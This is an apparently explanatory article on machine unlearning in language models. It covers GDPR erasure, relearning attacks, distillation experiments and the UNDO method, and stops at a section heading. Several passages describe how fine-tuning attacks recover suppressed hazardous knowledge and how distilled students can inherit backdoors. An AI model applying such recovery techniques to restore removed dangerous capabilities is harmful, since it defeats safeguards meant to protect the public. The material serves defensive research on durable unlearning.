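# Relearning resistance and privacy-style removal in unlearned language models

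## What can it mean for a language model to forget?

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove something a trained model has learned without retraining it from scratch. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015 (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026, *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*). Most early work focused on privacy, such as when a person asks a company to delete their data after the company has trained a model on it. The term now also covers a second aim.

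Data removal, the original aim, should leave the model as if it had never been trained on particular records. Capability removal should eliminate a skill or a body of knowledge so that it stays gone even when someone tries to restore it. Different people want these outcomes, and the tests for them differ.

### How a language model learns

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that computation, often billions of them. The model's error is usually measured by cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1 in 100 gives a loss of 4.6. Each training step shifts the weights slightly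 in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of text. Fine-tuning is the same process, but it starts from weights set by earlier training and generally uses far less text.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers to make a prediction. Each inner layer computes a vector, a long list of numbers, and these vectors are the model's hidden representations of the text. Nobody can look through the weights and find the ones that hold a given document. Deleting information from a model is therefore very different from deleting a row from a database, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*.

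Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Ordinary training gives a model only the token that came next, whereas a student gets the teacher's probability for every possible next token. The loss is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The student can start as a copy of an existing model or with random weights. A student that starts with random weights, called a fresh student, can learn from the teacher only through the teacher's outputs.

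### A model of English and Korean

The example throughout is a language model of 100 million weights that Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained for *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using two billion tokens of web text, half English and half Korean. This is the reference model, meaning the model before any unlearning. They also trained a model of the same design on the English half alone. This retrained model, which they call an oracle, shows how the reference model might have turned out without the Korean text.

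Suppose the developer wants the model to lose Korean altogether. Separately, a woman discovers that the Korean half of the data included letters she once posted online, and she wants them removed. The letters are hypothetical, but the models are real.

### Losing a capability

Korean is a harmless stand-in for dangerous abilities, such as knowledge that would help someone develop new cyberweapons. Developers could in principle filter out material that teaches these abilities before training, but precise filtering is impractical at the scale of modern training data. Lee and colleagues therefore look for ways to remove the abilities afterwards.

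Unlearning uses two collections of examples. The forget set shows what the model should lose, here Korean text, and the retain set shows what it should still do well, here English. Unlearning succeeds if the model performs well in English and poorly in Korean, even after someone has tried to get the model to use Korean. This last condition matters because a few rounds of fine-tuning can produce a suppressed model, which no longer shows Korean in ordinary use but may still hold the language in its weights.

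The standard test is a relearning attack, which trains the unlearned model further, usually on the forget set, to bring the removed knowledge back. Any model, including the English-only one, will learn Korean with enough training, so the fair standard is how fast the retrained model learns. Relearning resistance is how closely the unlearned model matches that pace. If it regains Korean much faster than the English-only model can learn it, some effect of the old training evidently remains.

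### Losing particular records

The letter writer has a different complaint, and in the European Union she can cite Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. A request needs one of six grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, and an organisation can refuse it under five exceptions, including freedom of expression. People use this right often. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's privacy regulators, and its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) counts more than 500 final decisions on erasure in the EDPB's register. Erasure is the most common topic there.

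Whether the right applies to a model itself is less settled. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), regulators cannot assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract the personal data of people in the training set or obtain it by querying the model. If a model fails that test, people must be able to exercise their rights over the model as well as the dataset, according to *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, guidance from the French regulator CNIL.

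*Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes full retraining as very costly but widely considered the option most faithful to the GDPR. It reports open disagreement about whether people can demand it. Some legal scholars hold that Article 17 entitles a person to request full retraining, since no other method has a proven guarantee. CNIL holds that the cost is so high that an organisation may in principle reject the request. Unlearning appeals to both camps because it might achieve the same result for less money.

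Deleting the letters from the company's files would not be enough. As Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) pointed out in *Descent-to-Delete*, that protects future models but does not remove the letters' influence on the existing one.

The most obvious sign that a training text has influenced a model is verbatim memorisation, the model's ability to continue the text word for word from its opening. For example, a model that has memorised a letter can produce the second line when given the first. Most training texts probably leave no sign this obvious.

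Membership inference means guessing, from a model's behaviour or weights, whether a given example was in its training data. One simple clue is the loss, because models tend to predict texts they were trained on slightly better than comparable texts they weren't. An attacker might therefore detect that a letter was in the training data even if the model could never reproduce it. The attacker needs to have a copy of the letter already, so they learn only that it was in the training data. That fact can be sensitive in itself, for instance if the developer collected the letters from a support forum for people with a particular illness.

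### A formal definition of data removal

The phrase "as if the letters had never been used" can be made precise. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) set out an early framework for deleting one person's data from a trained model. Neel and colleagues adopted the framework's approximate form, which borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory for limiting how much any single record can affect a published result.

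The definition compares distributions of models, not two individual models, because training involves chance. The random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Retraining twice without the letters, with two seeds, gives two slightly different models, and running the unlearning procedure twice does the same. Data removal succeeds to the extent that the spread of models from unlearning coincides with the spread from retraining. Formally, an unlearning procedure is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

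Pr[unlearned model is in R] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[retrained model is in R] + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. In words, no property of a model may be much more likely after unlearning than after retraining, or much less likely. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small extra margin.

Suppose R is the set of models that give the opening of one letter a suspiciously high probability, and 2 percent of retrained models fall in R by chance. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the share of unlearned models in R must be between about 1.7 and 2.3 percent. There is a lower limit because a model that gives the letter an unusually low probability also differs from one that was never trained on it.

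The inequality also limits how reliably anyone can tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, used the inequality to score a competition in which nearly 1,200 teams tried to remove some users' photographs from a model that guesses age from faces. With the values above, an examiner who receives one model and must say whether it was unlearned or retrained will be wrong at least 47 percent of the time, if both kinds of error are equally likely. Random guessing would be wrong 50 percent of the time. At ε = 3 the guarantee is weak, because it permits an error rate below 5 percent.

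In exact unlearning, both ε and δ are zero, so the two distributions are identical. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, note that this requires more than agreement on a finite list of prompts. Retraining from scratch without the deleted records achieves it by construction. Developers can reduce the computation by splitting the data among several sub-models at the outset and later retraining only the ones that used the deleted records. Bogen and colleagues observe that this works only if the model's developers planned for it.

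Any looser standard is called approximate unlearning. For convex models, where every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum, Neel and colleagues proved an (ε, δ) guarantee for a method that takes a few corrective training steps and then adds random noise to the weights. Language models are not convex, and *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes enforcing the formal guarantee for them without exact retraining as an open problem. In practice, the value of ε is therefore usually unknown, and researchers rely on tests such as membership inference instead. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the main families of gradient-based methods, including those that estimate each record's influence and those that edit selected parts of a model, and found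 none that achieved equivalence to retraining without the forget set.

Even a perfect score doesn't rule out leaks, because the definition concerns only the model after deletion, and someone who kept the earlier version can compare the two. Graßhoff and colleagues cite studies in which such comparisons made membership inference easier or even let attackers reconstruct the deleted data, and the risk extends to exact methods.

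Data removal also does not guarantee that a model will lack the information in the removed data. If newspapers in the training data reported the same events as the letters, the retrained model will still be able to describe those events, and a correctly unlearned model should too. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues conclude that if the records in the forget set had little influence on the model in the first place, unlearning should leave the model as it is. This might well apply to a few letters among a billion tokens of Korean. Leaving the model unchanged may not satisfy the owner of the letters, but it is correct by this definition.

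### Two kinds of forget set

Both aims involve a "forget set", but the term means something different in each. For the letter writer, the forget set is the part of the training data that contains exactly her letters. The retain set is all the remaining data, including all the other Korean text, so the retrained model for her request can still process Korean well.

For a developer who wants to remove a model's Korean, the forget set is a sample of the ability to be removed. Lee and colleagues suppressed the unwanted ability almost perfectly with labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01 percent of the training data. The examples need not come from the training data, as long as they illustrate the ability, but the effect has to extend to Korean outside the sample. The retrained model for this request is the English-only model.

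A sample also leaves unclear exactly what the model should forget, such as whether Korean names in English news stories count as Korean. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, raise the same problem with bomb-making, where someone has to decide whether to remove only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of ordinary chemistry as well. They regard this as a policy choice that no dataset can settle, so they would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for data removal. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues propose almost the reverse, calling data removal "untraining" and using "unlearning" only for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour from examples of it. Readers therefore have to check which meaning a paper uses.

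Removing the letters clearly does not remove Korean, since a model can lose every trace of one correspondent and remain fluent. Whether removing Korean also removes the letters is harder to say. The letters are in Korean, and the English-only model never saw them, so an unlearned model that matched the English-only model in distribution would have lost them along with the language. But developers usually test capability removal by measuring how well the model handles Korean in general and how fast it improves with new training, and a handful of letters barely affects either measurement. These tests therefore leave open whether anyone could still tell that a model once trained on those letters, even if it has lost Korean and regains it no faster than a model that never had it.

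## Why do most unlearned models relearn so quickly?

A little further training undoes most current unlearning methods. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make models resist such training and found that several hundred steps or fewer consistently defeated them. Researchers broadly agree that relearning is fast but disagree about why. The evidence on both points comes from relearning tests, which are easy to run badly.

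### How a relearning test works

A relearning test measures how quickly a relearning attack works. Lee and colleagues trained each of their models on Korean web text for 500 steps, using eight passages of up to 2,048 tokens per step. A full run covered about 8 million tokens, less than 1 percent of the Korean in the reference model's original training. Every five steps, they measured the model's loss on a separate sample of 500,000 Korean tokens.

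The outcome depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. A very low rate barely changes the model in 500 steps and a very high one ruins the model, so a model can look resistant simply because the tester picked a poor rate. Lee and colleagues repeated every run at ten rates between 0.000001 and 0.001, and at each check they kept the best Korean score any of the ten runs had reached. Joining these scores gives the worst-case curve, which estimates how much a well-prepared adversary could recover in a given number of steps.

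Searching over training settings can change whether a method appears to resist relearning. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested a model protected by RepNoise, a technique meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, and recovered the hidden information after trying many learning rates and training lengths. Even a search over ten learning rates can miss other settings that matter. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) got faster recovery from LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, than from training the whole model. They also saw recovery peak partway through a run and then fade, so a tester who checks only at the end can miss it.

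Some researchers instead count the steps a model needs to reach a fixed score. *Lost but not erased* (2026) applies this measure to speech models that had learned one language and then lost it while learning another. These models reached a chosen accuracy in the old language in fewer steps than models that had never known it.

Both versions need a retrained model for comparison, since any model will eventually learn the removed material if trained on it. Deeb and Roger call the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with measuring relearning time. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 1 billion weights on a mixture of forget and retain data and scored how much of the removed answers each could reproduce. After this training, the score of a model that had originally trained only on the retain data rose from 0.064 to 0.071, while that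 of a model treated with RMU, a popular method that scrambles hidden representations of the unwanted text, rose from 0.105 to 0.742.

The tester also has to check that the unlearned model still works, because general damage to a model can keep it from relearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning tests on 11 unlearned versions of an 8-billion-weight model. Some of them recovered very little, but only because unlearning had ruined their behaviour on everything else.

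### The oracle-matching experiment

Many unlearning methods train a model to produce the outputs it would have produced had it never seen the unwanted data. Lee and colleagues asked what would happen if such a method worked almost perfectly. As the teacher in distillation, they used the English-only model, whose outputs are exactly the ones such a method aims for. No developer would do this in practice, because anyone who has the English-only model has no need to unlearn.

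Two student models learned to match the predictions of the English-only teacher. One started as the reference model, which was already good at Korean, and the other started from scratch. Both had the teacher's 100-million-parameter design and trained on the same even mix of English and Korean text. The teacher predicted Korean poorly, so the students learned to make the same poor predictions. Both students' divergence from the teacher fell almost to zero.

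Lee and colleagues then ran the 500-step relearning test on the teacher and both students. The student that had started as the reference model regained Korean quickly, while the fresh student learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The gap appeared in the worst-case curves and at each learning rate.

They repeated the experiment with arithmetic, using models of 300 million weights and a million generated problems, written as equations or as short stories about marbles or cookies. The retain set was addition and subtraction, and the forget set was multiplication and division. The retrained model's data had extra English text in place of the forget set. Relearning again ran for 500 steps, this time on about 2 million tokens of multiplication and division mixed with English. The score was the share of correct answers. As before, the student that had once been able to multiply recovered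 fast, while the fresh student relearned at about the same rate as the retrained model.

The students in each pair had the same design, teacher and distillation data, and nearly the same outputs. They differed in their starting weights, which must therefore explain the gap in relearning speed. The students matched the teacher closely but not exactly, so their outputs may have differed slightly. Such differences seem unlikely to matter much, since the fresh student relearned slowly despite its own inexact match. A more serious limitation is that these models are tiny by current standards.

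### Why equal outputs can hide unequal weights

A model with only two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. It multiplies its input x by b and then by a, so its output is a × b × x. If a is zero, the output is zero whatever b is. A model with a = 0 and b = 5 therefore gives the same output as one with a = 0 and b = 0.1 for every input.

We now train both models to output 5 when x = 1, with the loss ½(output − 5)². The gradient for a is (output − 5) × b, which is −25 in the model with b = 5 and −0.5 in the other. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step raises a to 0.25 in the first model, and its output rises to 1.25, a quarter of the way to the target. In the second model, a rises to 0.005 and the output reaches only 0.0005.

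Here b represents the machinery the reference model built for Korean, and a represents the connection through which it affects the output. Training on outputs can cut the connection without changing the machinery. Once the outputs match the teacher's, the loss is at its minimum, so training no longer changes the remaining weights.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar in models with 6 and 7 billion weights. Small changes near the output layer can lower a model's measured accuracy while leaving the features that earlier layers compute largely intact. In one set of runs, a single pass over the forget set brought accuracy on it back to about 77 percent for two of the unlearning methods, compared with 78.9 percent before unlearning. Relearning was fastest with the forget set and slower with retain data or unrelated text.

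### Testing on facts left out of the relearning text

Training an unlearned model on the forget set can both teach it the removed knowledge again and uncover knowledge that was still there. Developers could tell these effects apart by comparing the model with one retrained without the forget set, but they can rarely afford to retrain a large model. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by testing the model on removed facts that the relearning text didn't contain.

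One test used collections of facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. Researchers split each collection into five parts of 157 facts, made the model unlearn all five, then trained it on four and tested it on the fifth. Since the four parts don't reveal the answers in the fifth, a large gain on the fifth has to come from information already in the weights. Training on some facts can restore others because unlearning often gives the model a general tendency to answer such questions badly, and a few hundred correct answers can remove that tendency for all of them.

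Deeb and Roger also defined complete removal of information. Let θ be the model's weights after ordinary training, U the unlearning procedure, and Y the answer to a question that nobody could guess. Removal is complete only if the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is zero, so the unlearned weights contain no information about the answer. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the training data had reflected that, the unlearned weights should look no different apart from the randomness of training.

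The design depends on the facts being independent, so the researchers ran a check with invented people and random birth years. A model that had never seen these birthdays was trained on four of the five parts and scored at most 31.2 percent on the fifth, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

Every unlearning method tested did badly on facts that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had learned in its original training. After training on the other facts, the unlearned model reached at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same training. Stronger unlearning did not help much. In one series, RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25 percent, and the removed facts still came back.

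The invented birthdays were a partial exception. The model had learned them through fine-tuning just before unlearning, and for two of the three methods the recovery rate was below 35 percent. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge in a shallower form that is easier to remove. If so, tests that first teach a model fictional facts and then remove them will make unlearning look more effective than it is. TOFU, a widely used benchmark that covers 200 made-up authors, works this way.

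A failure to recover anything would not prove removal, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering one leaves the others hidden. The design also doesn't work for skills. Korean, for example, can't be divided into independent fifths, because learning four of them would help a great deal with the last. For a language, the retrained model is still the proper baseline.

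The 88 percent figure describes the methods of 2024. Some researchers have since built the missing baselines. Lee and colleagues did so with small models, and O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion weights on data from which they had filtered out text about hazardous biology. The larger models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on that subject, more than ten times as much as models treated with the best methods applied after training. Other researchers looked for the cause of fast relearning, hoping that understanding it would lead to better methods.

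### Recovery from other text

Earlier in 2024, Hu, Fu and colleagues showed in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that a model can relearn from text even less closely related to the removed material. They made a model memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, unlearned the excerpt, and then trained the model on general facts about the main characters. These facts included none of the excerpt's text, yet the model again reproduced some of the excerpt's wording. Hu and colleagues call this benign relearning.

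One explanation is that unlearning lowers the probability of each token in the forget set but leaves the associations between tokens in place. Researchers tested this with lists of common first names that repeated the pair "Anthony Mark". After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", and it began producing "Mark" again as well. The effect depended on how strong the association had been. When the original lists repeated the pair seven times, the model completed it on every test prompt after 17 steps of relearning. With three repetitions it did so on 23 percent of prompts, and with one it never did.

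In this account, text restores lost knowledge better the more closely it relates to that knowledge. A later benchmark, BLUR, sorted relearning texts by topic and reached the same conclusion, which Yoon and colleagues dispute. BLUR trained each model for a fixed number of passes over texts of different lengths, so some texts produced more training steps than others. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of steps and recorded peak recovery, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. For Harry Potter, placeholder text like "lorem ipsum" worked about as well as descriptions of the characters.

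They argue that the form of the sentences matters more. Using TOFU, they removed ten fictional authors from a model and tested whether it could still give their full names. One relearning text contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another contained questions phrased like the test, but about the full names of different authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, which unlearns by raising the loss on the forget set, relearning with the questions about the same authors recovered none of the names, even though the text contained them. Relearning with the questions phrased like the test brought the names back within a few steps.

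According to Yoon and colleagues, unlearned models relearn quickly because the forget set repeats phrases such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning therefore suppresses the phrase more than the name that follows, and any text that restores the phrase restores access to the name. They tested this by rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning. Unlearning then suppressed phrases and names evenly, and after 50 unlearning steps the names no longer returned. This is good evidence about TOFU, whose questions are unusually uniform. Ordinary web text is far less repetitive, so the effect may well be weaker for something like Korean.

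The two accounts are more similar than they seem. In a further test with the name lists, Hu and colleagues got 100 percent recovery from English text ending in "Anthony", but only 9 percent from Japanese text ending in "Anthony", no better than gibberish. Lists of women's names, which had the right form but not the name, gave 20 percent. These results suggest that high recovery needed both the right name and the right form.

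### How far the weights move, and which ones

Image classifiers also relearn, so sentence structure can't fully explain the effect. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made small classifiers unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Accuracy on these pictures fell to about 50 percent, matching that of a model retrained without them. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on only the retain set, which excludes the removed pictures. For several unlearning methods, accuracy on the removed pictures rose to nearly 100 percent, while the retrained model stayed at about 50 percent.

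The relearning tests deliberately used unusual pictures. A retrained model already recognises a typical aeroplane, so tests on typical pictures can't distinguish good unlearning from bad. Tests on a letter that resembles thousands of others would have the same problem.

Siddiqui and colleagues trace fast relearning to how little the weights had moved. They measured the L2 distance between the original and unlearned models, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding weights. The methods whose models relearned fastest had changed the weights least. They found a similar pattern when they mixed the weights of the two models in varying proportions. For the vulnerable methods, accuracy stayed high at every proportion, whereas between the original and the retrained model it collapsed partway. They then deliberately pushed models further from the original, for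 example by adding random noise to every weight and repairing the damage with retain data. This made the models much more resistant to relearning but somewhat less accurate on new images. Lee and colleagues' method UNDO also damages the weights before distillation.

Chen and colleagues object that random damage changes a model's weights a lot without removing anything in particular. They argue that resistance depends on which weights change. In their method, a weight is important for forgetting if it is large and its input is more active on forget data than on retain data. Their score is how closely the changes align with these weights, minus how closely they align with the weights that matter for retain data.

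This could work because a weight's gradient is proportional to the activity of its input, just as the gradient for a in the two-weight model was proportional to b. If retain data never activates a weight's input, training on that data can't undo a change to the weight. The argument weakens when the relearning text includes forget data, which does activate those inputs, so Chen and colleagues tested that harder case. Across 30 working models, the rank correlation with the amount of recovery was −0.78 for their score and −0.36 for plain distance, where −1 would be perfect prediction. In a 3-billion-weight model, for example, a pruning method moved the weights more than 100 times as far as a common fine-tuning method did, yet the pruned model recovered more of the removed answers.

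The score clearly separates pruning from fine-tuning, but it ranks fine-tuning methods, which most developers use, only roughly. The pruning method that Chen and colleagues built on this idea also lowered a 14-billion-weight model's result on a general knowledge test from 79 to 67 percent. Distance still seems to matter somewhat, since the most resistant models in both studies had moved far, but many models that moved far were simply damaged.

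### Dominant and minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, study hidden representations instead of weights. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to an 8-billion-weight model's hidden representations of the forget set. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor components account for the rest. Unlearning shifted the representations mainly along the dominant components and very little along the minor ones. Relearning then reversed the shifts along the dominant components, often by more than 90 percent, but reversed the shifts along the minor ones much less.

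With a simplified linear model of training, they derive a formula for the share of the change along component k that relearning reverses after T steps:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σₖ² × T)

Here σₖ² is the variance along the component and c is a constant. By the time relearning has reversed 90 percent of the change along a dominant component, it has reversed only about 2 percent along a component with a hundredth of the variance. The derivation assumes that the relearning text varies along the same dominant directions as the forget set, which is plausible for more Korean text but less so for unrelated text.

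If this is right, unlearning should last longer when it acts on the minor components. Xiao and colleagues removed the dominant part of each representation before computing the unlearning loss, and tested the effect using Deeb and Roger's design with multiple-choice questions about computer security. The original model scored 57.6 percent, and guessing would score about 25. After relearning, a model unlearned with a strong existing combination of methods scored 37.2 percent, and adding the new step lowered this to 31.6 percent. Removing the same number of middle-ranking or random directions made almost no difference, which suggests that the gain depends on removing the dominant ones. But when the step was added to plain RMU, it lowered the score after relearning only from 54.6 to 53.9 percent. Most of the progress on this test since 2024 came from the existing combination, part of which also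 filters out dominant components, but from the gradients.

These explanations may partly describe the same thing. Training changes a model most along the directions that its training text exercises. Sentences with the same structure produce similar gradients, retain data leaves some weights inactive, and dominant components are by definition the ones that text exercises most. Unlearning by fine-tuning changes the model where gradients are large, and gradients are large in the same places during relearning. This is an inference, since none of these studies compared all the explanations on the same models. The oracle-matching experiment doesn't show which explanation is right either. A fresh student is far from the reference model in every weight, has no suppressed phrases to restore and has built all its representations anew, so any of these differences could explain why it relearns more slowly.

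## How does distillation make forgetting harder to reverse?

The oracle-matching experiment used the English-only model as the teacher, but a developer usually has only the reference model. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a procedure they call Unlearn-and-Distill, which fine-tunes the reference model to suppress Korean and then trains a fresh student to match the suppressed model's outputs.

### Suppressing the unwanted ability

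The team compared three methods for the first step. Each minimises a loss with one term for the forget set and one for the retain set. Gradient Difference (GradDiff) uses

L = −L_forget + L_retain

where both terms are cross-entropy losses. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting Korean while keeping it good at English. Maximizing Entropy (MaxEnt) uses

L = L_uniform + L_retain

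where L_uniform is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions on Korean text and a uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. The third method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), works on hidden representations:

L = L_misdirect + L_preserve

Both terms are mean squared errors. The first pushes the representations of forget text, at chosen layers, towards a random direction, and the second keeps the representations of retain text close to those of the original model.

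GradDiff and MaxEnt suppressed Korean in only 100 steps, with four passages per step. MaxEnt raised the reference model's Korean loss from 3.47 to 12.38. Spreading probability evenly over the model's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would give a loss of 12.45, so MaxEnt had removed nearly all preference between tokens. GradDiff raised the loss to 35.1, far worse than guessing. The English loss rose only slightly, from 4.94 to 4.99 under MaxEnt and 5.08 under GradDiff. RMU was less selective, raising the English loss to 5.46 and the Korean loss only to 7.27, even at the lowest of eight learning rates.

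None of these methods trains the model to match the predictions an English-only model would make. The suppressed models are bad at Korean in artificial ways, so it wasn't obvious that they would make useful teachers.

### Training the fresh student

The student has the same design as the teacher. At each position in a text, its loss is the forward KL divergence

KL(T‖S) = Σ T(v) × ln(T(v) / S(v))

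where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give it. "Forward" means that the teacher's probabilities do the weighting, so the student loses most by underrating tokens that the teacher considers likely.

Distillation used the same texts that had trained the reference model, including those from the forget domain. Half of the text the student processed was therefore Korean, and if the letter writer's letters had been in the original data, the student would have processed them too.

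The student still didn't learn Korean, because it was trained to match the teacher's distribution rather than predict the actual next token. A MaxEnt teacher gives nearly the same probability to every token, whatever the Korean text says. The actual next token becomes part of the student's input for the following prediction, but training doesn't reward the student for predicting it.

Only the small sample used in the suppression step needs labels, and it is less than 0.01 percent of the training data. The distillation texts need none, whereas perfect filtering would require a label for every document.

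Lee and colleagues then ran their 500-step relearning test on the suppressed models, the students distilled from them and the retrained models. The students regained the lost ability considerably more slowly than their teachers, both on average across learning rates and against the worst-case adversary. In some combinations of method and task, the student's relearning curve was close to the retrained model's. Matching the retrained model is a demanding standard, but it does not guarantee that the ability will stay lost. Lee has noted that in arithmetic even the retrained model reached about 50 percent under this attack.

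### What a weak teacher passes on

RMU produced the worst teacher for arithmetic. The reference model answered about 87 percent of problems correctly in both the retain set (addition and subtraction) and the forget set (multiplication and division). After unlearning with MaxEnt, its accuracy was 80 percent on the retain set and 1.3 percent on the forget set, compared with 62 and 6.8 percent after RMU. The student distilled from the RMU model relearned multiplication more slowly than its teacher but clearly faster than the retrained model. Lee and colleagues suggest that the result depends on how well the teacher separates the two abilities.

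Accuracy can also make a teacher look safer than it is. Suppose a suppressed model answers a multiplication problem with a meaningless token 70 percent of the time, the right answer 20 percent of the time, and each of two wrong answers 5 percent of the time. Its most likely output is always wrong, so it scores zero on a test that counts only that output. A student that copied the 70 percent but divided the rest evenly among the three answers would have a KL divergence of about 0.069. The student can remove that loss only by learning which answer is right, and doing this for thousands of problems would require learning some multiplication.

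The team's method failed on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models. They suppressed a small teacher's ability to tell stories involving trees and distilled it into a small student, which proved vulnerable to relearning. They believe that filtering out the tree stories before training would have prevented this. Trees are much harder to separate from the rest of the stories than Korean is from English. They appear in stories on many subjects, so the teacher's predictions may have carried information about them in many places.

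Another approach would be to keep an unsuppressed teacher and leave the forget texts out of the distillation data. In a preliminary experiment with TinyStories, the student still performed well on the forget data, even though it had seen only the teacher's predictions on retain data. The approach worked better in the English and Korean setting, where the two kinds of text have little in common.

Addie Foote, one of Lee's co-authors, explained the failure with an example. Suppose a teacher model has learned that a company has one data centre in Oslo and one in Lyon, and the developer wants to remove the Oslo fact. Filtering deletes every sentence that mentions Oslo but keeps "The company's data centre is in Lyon". When predicting the last word of that sentence, the teacher gives both cities a high probability, so the student learns about Oslo from a sentence about Lyon.

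Abilities can transfer through text that is even less related to them. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned a task whose answers were sets of four integers. A student then trained on the teacher's predictions for 250,000 continuations of word sequences and 10,000 general instructions, with all digits and task words filtered out. A student that matched the teacher's probabilities learned the task. A student trained only on text sampled from the teacher learned the answer format but did worse than always guessing the average.

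*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports a similar difference for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, here by making it refuse to answer. Students that trained on sampled text inherited little of this behaviour, but students that matched probabilities, as they do in Unlearn-and-Distill, could inherit considerably more.

A randomly initialized student probably has some protection. Lee points to research in which traits passed through unrelated text only when the teacher and student had started from the same weights. The student in *Beyond Owls*, by contrast, was an already trained model with 35 billion weights. Random initialization can't help, however, when the teacher's probabilities directly reveal the unwanted fact, as in the Oslo example.

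### Damaging the weights only partly

Training a fresh student costs about as much as training a model from scratch. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. Its student starts as a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

perturbed weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × noise

The mixing coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β sets the size of the noise, which comes from a standard method for initializing a new model's weights. With α = 0 the student is an exact copy of the suppressed model, and with α = 1 and β = 1 it is a newly initialized model.

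For a single weight of 0.5, a noise value of 0.2, α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the old weight contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the noise contributes 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.012, so the new weight is 0.212. With these values of α and β, which the team used for its main comparison, UNDO mostly shrinks the weights and adds only a little noise.

Distillation then repairs the student. Training stops when the student reaches 95 percent of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the original training data. More damage takes longer to repair, so α lets a developer trade computation for resistance. Lee and colleagues measured resistance as the share of the gap between the suppressed model and the retrained model that UNDO closed:

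resistance = (P_UNDO − P_suppressed) / (P_retrained − P_suppressed)

where P is performance on the forget set after relearning. A score of 0 means that UNDO added nothing, and a score of 1 means that it matched the retrained model.

In the language task, resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with computation, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55 for a meaningful gain. Lee and colleagues report that closing half the gap took about 30 percent of the computation of retraining. At its strongest settings, UNDO matched the retrained model with 60 to 80 percent of the computation. The most recent version of their paper, published at NeurIPS, gives the same figures.

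These percentages count training steps, so they may overstate the saving in computation. The teacher must also process the text in each distillation step, which would typically add about a third to the computation unless the developer had stored the teacher's predictions. The main saving might then be in labelling.

The team compared UNDO, at α = 0.6, with three methods that others had designed to make unlearning more robust. Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM) looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss, so that fine-tuning might also have less effect. RepNoise, which Deeb and Roger had already broken, adds noise to the hidden representations of unwanted material. UNDIAL uses distillation like UNDO but doesn't damage the whole model first. After 40 and 500 steps of relearning, UNDO had the best combination of retained and removed ability in both tasks, while SAM and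 RepNoise deteriorated badly under the longer attack. UNDO also used far more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show which method is best for a fixed amount of computation.

### Whether shrinking only changes the scale

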